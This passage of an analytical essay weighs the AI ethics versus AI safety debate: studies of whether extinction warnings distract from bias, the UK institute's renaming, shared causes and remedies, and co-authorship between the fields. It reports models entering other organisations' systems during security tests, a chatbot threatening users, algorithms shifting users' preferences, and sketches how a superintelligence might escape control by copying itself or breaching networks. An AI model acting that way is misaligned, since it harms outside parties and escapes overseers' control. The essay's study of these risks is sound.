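They also found that participants were already more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them.

### What the experiments leave out

These results are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But most of the critics were concerned about other effects, such as those on resources and legislation (Buolamwini) or on regulators (Hanna and Bender).

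Ratings can all rise together, because people can rate extinction higher without rating bias lower, but newspapers and parliaments have limited room. The experiments also didn't replace stories about bias with stories about extinction; participants read five items that the control group didn't. Outside the experiments, an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about bias, so readers never get a chance to respond to it.

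The participants also saw only a few headlines, whereas the critics objected to months of coverage. Still, politicians pay some attention to what voters worry about, so public indifference to present harms could plausibly have led to weaker laws. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction stories caused such indifference.

### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues set out to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages included three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 of these questions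 and so saw each message about three times on average.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, it came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

So some present harms mobilize people better than extinction does, but others hardly do. Inequality, which is close to the central concern of AI ethics, was among the weaker themes. Mental health was too, mostly because of one badly received message about an AI therapist. The method also measures only the relative appeal of the six themes, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade. Nobody in the study had to sign anything, and people in focus groups who cared about jobs rarely saw them as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

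Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe that AI could cause human extinction and want to build public demand for regulation that would reduce the risk. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think it will work better than warning about extinction. If they are right, people who warn about extinction may be missing a chance to win support for rules that would help with both present harms and future risks, a drawback that the critics seldom mention.

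### Searches, grants and laws

Swoboda and colleagues say that attention to present harms has held up, relying largely on a December 2023 comparison of five kinds of evidence: policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, funding and the history of environmentalism.

The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which is evidence against the idea that concern about extinction had displaced these issues. But at the international AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also put global warming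 ahead of local problems such as air pollution, but future risk still took up most of a limited agenda.

Searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organizations mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023, and several of those researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. A statistical analysis of the searches found that more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, with no clear effect for most topics. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Environmentalism is a looser parallel, because rich countries had mostly dealt with their worst air pollution before they began to worry about the climate.

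These figures are all hard to interpret because interest in AI as a whole rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, so interest in nearly every AI topic probably grew. Suppose newspapers went from 100 stories about AI a month to 500, and from 20 about bias to 40. Coverage of bias would have doubled while its share of the total fell from 20 percent to 8 percent. Both sides could cite these numbers as proof, but the numbers wouldn't show how many stories about bias would have appeared if nobody had mentioned extinction.

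The evidence is also old. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Newer figures suggest that extinction held the public's attention only briefly, if at all. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit. Warnings about extinction hadn't raised searches for "AI regulation" either. Those were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

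Work on present harms also continues to receive funding. The Humanity AI program's $500 million exceeds the $336 million that Loi and colleagues count in Open Philanthropy funding for safety research, though the two sums cover different periods and purposes.

### The UK institute that dropped bias

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the summit. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and that it would work on "the most serious risks", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

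This appears to support the distraction claim, since a public body created amid worries about extinction had dropped its focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned".

Ten days later Kyle (2025) played down the change in *AI Security Institute*, telling Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checks that AI systems are safe to adopt) and a program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But according to eWeek, the institute's stated goal in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, so its stated remit had covered bias.

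When the government dropped bias from the institute's work, it was choosing some present harms over others. In its announcement, it justified the change by national security, crime and economic growth, and mentioned neither extinction nor machines escaping control. One would expect it to mention at least one of these if fear of extinction had been the reason. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, and the institute gained a new team to work on criminal misuse, including AI-made abuse images.

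The timing also better fits a separate political choice. Policymakers had moved away from existential risk days earlier at the Paris AI summit, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* notes. AI Now, which has no wish to excuse people who talk about extinction, also interprets the change as a turn towards defense and national security in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025).

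A critic could still argue that safety researchers had taught the government to rank risks by how bad they could get, and that bias would inevitably rank low as a result. This objection has some support, since loss of control stayed within the institute's remit and Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the government could not ignore risks "from the models themselves". But the list also included fraud, which a government that ranked risks only by their worst case would probably have left out.

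It is also unclear how much work on bias Britain lost. Kyle named the programs that would continue it but gave no budgets for them or for any earlier work on bias at the institute.

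## Whether present harms and loss of control are separate problems

The example Russell uses to open his case about control suggests that present harms and future risk are sometimes the same problem, though anyone who asks which should come first assumes they are separate.

### The algorithm that changes its users

In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies typically set them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. An algorithm can increase click-through by learning what each user likes and showing them more of it, but Russell points out that it can also do so by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. An algorithm with millions of users could therefore find by trial and error, without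 any understanding of politics, which sequences of items push people toward the extremes.

This is the King Midas problem again. The company asked for clicks and left out everything else its users might care about, such as keeping their own opinions. If Russell is right, political polarization is both a present harm and a small failure of control.

Later research supports the mechanism better than it supports the effect on real users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues argued that a system trained to maximize engagement over a long period has a direct incentive to change its users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. In their experiments, which used only simulated users, a system could avoid manipulating users and still engage them if its objective penalized unnatural shifts in their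 preferences.

Experiments on real users have found little or no effect on political attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo the effect of years of algorithmic feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered people's feeds on X to show more or less hostile political content. This moved feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The order of posts can therefore change people's political feelings a little, but neither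 experiment shows that a commercial algorithm has learned to make its users more predictable.

The example also has a weakness that no experiment would fix. The company hardly lost control of the algorithm, even if users did. It got the clicks it asked for, and although it could have changed the objective whenever it liked, it had a financial reason not to.

### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan are AI researchers who helped to write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for *TIME*, they respond to the complaint that the statement distracts from present harms by arguing, more generally, that present harms and extinction risk have the same root causes.

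One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI that reliably does what its designers intend. For example, software meant to allocate health care according to need used the cost of patients' past care to estimate that need. Because of institutional racism, health systems had spent less on Black patients, so the software discriminated against them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI in the name of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove them into poverty.

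The health care example is apt because the designers, like Midas, specified something other than what they wanted. But other present harms happen when AI does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool because it picks people who resemble the current staff. The applicants it rejects may suffer discrimination even though the employer still controls the tool, and making it follow the employer's wishes more closely would only make the discrimination more consistent.

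| Present harm | Did the owner want this result? | Would better control by the owner help? |
|---|---|---|
| Care software that underrates Black patients' needs | No | Yes |
| A feed that makes its users more extreme | Perhaps not, but it is profitable | Only if the owner gives up some clicks |
| A hiring tool that favors people like the current staff | Yes | No |
| Face recognition that tracks a government's critics | Yes | No |
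| Software that replaces workers | Yes | No, and it may speed up the losses |

The lower rows show that much depends on who keeps power over the machines. Brauner and Chan write that their two causes contribute to "many instances" of harm, but they don't claim that these causes explain everything. They also write that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

### Shared remedies

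Problems with different causes can still have the same remedy. Brauner and Chan propose four:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that AI companies use
- independent audits
- human oversight of critical decisions
- more money for safety and for research on social effects

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) add a political argument in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They think each kind of risk strengthens the case for regulating AI at every stage, from design to changes after release. Laws against present harms would give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear, which is easier than starting from nothing. Concern about catastrophe could win support for regulation from people who care little about privacy or discrimination. One of their examples is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.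 The same tests can reveal toxic answers, dangerous knowledge and strange behavior in unfamiliar situations.

This works well for audits, testing and legal liability, but less well for rules that apply only to the largest systems. A government that monitors large amounts of computing power would never notice a small program that sorts job applications. Swoboda and colleagues report that Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's bill on catastrophic risk. He argued that the bill's focus on the biggest models left out smaller, specialized ones that might do as much damage.

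Sometimes a remedy for one problem makes the other worse. Tokson and colleagues think laws on immediate harms might discourage companies from releasing models openly, which they consider an advantage because open models are hard to regulate. But Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that limits on open release could hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Legislators would have to choose between these aims even if the two communities got along well. Tokson and colleagues accept that many uses of AI need their own rules, and the hiring tool is surely one of them.

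### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and colleagues use the overlap to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Brauner and Chan. They argue that if work on present harms also blocks the routes to extinction, preventing extinction doesn't need to be a global priority.

Richards and colleagues begin with how one species drives another extinct: by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. A machine could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran themselves, and people could stop at each step toward that. AI could kill on a huge scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such systems, and campaigners should oppose them anyway. A clever machine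 might also manipulate people into helping it. Richards and colleagues think the best defense is to work on existing scams and misinformation, much as companies train their staff to recognize phishing.

Swoboda and colleagues reply by separating the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, which they think would probably fail. A machine far better than people at almost everything could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places. Switching it off might also shut down systems that people depend on.

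That reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A machine that can outthink any one person could not necessarily defeat all people together, especially while they run the power stations. But Richards and colleagues also assume too much when they say that a machine dependent on people would want to preserve them. If it needed people for only ten years, that need would give it no reason to preserve them afterward.

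The earlier checkpoint is to avoid building a dangerous machine, as Steven Pinker also advises. Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising, but it requires people to recognize the danger in time and then cooperate. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter called for. OpenAI's decision in 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can sometimes see a problem and stop, but getting every company to stop is much harder.

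A checkpoint is also useful only if the people there know what to look for. Training people to spot phishing may help against a manipulative machine, but it won't reveal whether a new model is trying to manipulate its testers. Swoboda and colleagues make a related point about the argument that reducing human failings is enough because such failings lie behind every AI disaster. Someone has to study the disasters to find out which failings matter. Richards and colleagues partly accept this, since they want some research on extinction to continue, but they object to the words "global priority".

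### A control failure in the present

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" were never very accurate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that control failures might do serious damage within a decade, "if not already". They add that "near-term" can make people sound short-sighted, while "long-term" is flattering to people who use it to describe themselves. Häggström has proposed dropping the time labels.

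Events in 2026 strengthened the case for this. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described four incidents in which its models entered other organizations' real systems during security tests. The company judged the behavior misaligned and serious, though not a new kind of misalignment. It found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, with no sign of goals beyond those tasks.

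These incidents involve both present harm and loss of control. The outside organizations have the same claim to redress as anyone else injured by a company's product. The cause is the one Russell warned of, a machine that pursues its task at the expense of things its makers care about. Someone who wants to deal with near-term problems first would now have to include some research on control.

These incidents fall far short of the permanent loss of control described in Russell's book. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and a better-isolated test would have prevented the damage. The incidents are therefore evidence that control can fail in today's systems, but much weaker evidence about whether people could recover from a failure in a far more capable one. They also show a limit of using audits to address both problems, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed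 misbehavior this severe. The company had never run a test with the same mixture of real and simulated features.

### Who owns the word "safety"

If the problems overlap this much, perhaps one field should study them all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety is that field, and define it as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether a biased decision or a catastrophe. They say many safety researchers would agree with this in principle but in practice treat the field as the study of future catastrophes.

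Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best argument is that the narrower definition hides shared causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things. A researcher who studies only one may miss something useful about the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences.

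A safety researcher might worry that catastrophes would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still come first, but only if it reduced harm the most, which they suspect it wouldn't. The dispute over priorities would therefore continue after the merger, as an argument between colleagues over a shared budget.

Their definition also leaves out some of what AI ethics is about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. Suppose a city lets a private company's software decide who gets public housing, and the software decides well. Residents may still object that nobody elected the company, and calling this a safety problem would miss their objection.

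Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that safety research is already broad. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk each addresses. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest group, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

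The review is broad partly because its search covered papers on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. This picked up much ordinary engineering whose authors may never have considered themselves AI safety researchers. The search also left out online forums and most preprints, and it ended in November 2023. Still, the review shows that plenty of people make AI safer without holding any view about extinction. Whether they work in the same field as Russell depends partly on how one defines the field.

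### How separately the communities publish

Researchers can agree that their problems overlap and still never work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics and classified each by its keywords. They then examined coauthorship among researchers with at least two papers in the set.

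Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same community. The figure would be about 50 percent if two groups of roughly equal size chose partners at random, so the gap is real. But they also classify 51 percent of these authors as "mixed", meaning that their papers contain keywords from both fields. That much overlap is hard to reconcile with such a sharp division.

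Roytburg and Miller report that safety authors collaborate within their own group 73.5 percent of the time, and ethics authors 68.2 percent. Those figures fit the overall within-group rate of 83.1 percent if about 47 percent of collaborations join two safety authors, 36 percent join two ethics authors and 17 percent join one of each. These shares add up to 100 percent without a separate group for mixed authors. The calculation therefore seems either to leave mixed authors out or to assign each of them to a side, and either choice makes the division look deeper than it is.

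Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections between the fields depend on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 percent after the labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

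Co-authorship doesn't measure whether people read each other's work or trust each other. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, and the names of everyone who had commented on their draft, because the subject was so sensitive. This is some evidence that trust is low. They think the two communities have a lot in common, including support for many of the same policies. But they also say that the two disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that safety researchers tend to weigh everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics researchers tend to put people who are already disadvantaged first. Joint conferences might narrow the first disagreement, which is about facts, but may do less to narrow the second, which is about values.

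### An association for both

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found, is the largest attempt so far to bring the communities together. He was its president pro tempore in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments. The Future of Life Institute, which recommended a further $1.95 million for the association in July 2026, describes the association's mission as ensuring that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". According to the CDAC Network, the association has more than 2,000 members and works on both the technical foundations of safe AI and enforceable rules that go beyond companies regulating themselves.

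People from both sides attend the conferences. Forrester lists Geoffrey Hinton and Margaret Mitchell among the prominent figures at the first, two years after Mitchell had criticized the pause letter for ignoring active harms. The second, in Paris in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* reports that a researcher presented an index of AI and human rights there, on a panel about human values and social norms.

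Safety and ethics researchers can share a venue without working together. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their paper with the association in mind, observe that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggest sessions that require technical and social researchers to write papers together. They also propose tests that a model could pass only if it were both fair to different groups and hard to trick into misbehaving.

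### A critic who accepts the long-term risk

AlgorithmWatch investigates present harms, but in its 2025 position paper, Loi and colleagues write that they take long-term risks seriously. They object to making artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, the sole focus of policy. They argue that treating such AI as inevitable leads people to ask how to align superintelligence with human values instead of whether anyone should build it.

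Loi and colleagues accept that work on accountability now and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They suggest that violations of human rights could weaken democracy, that weak democracies could then fail to cooperate, and that this could leave the world unable to deal with an existential threat. They admit that more research is needed to show whether safety researchers neglect such routes. But they say cooperation between the two kinds of work breaks down when longtermists count all future people, because no present harm can then outweigh even a small chance of extinction.

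This is a fair objection to longtermism, but Russell's argument for starting early and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case don't depend on longtermism. Neither argument assumes that superintelligence is unstoppable.

Loi and colleagues' second objection is that adding up costs and benefits leaves no proper place for rights, which is also a problem for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For example, a government might reduce the risk of catastrophe by monitoring everything people do with powerful computers. Most people would want to know the limits on this monitoring, even if they thought the catastrophe quite likely.
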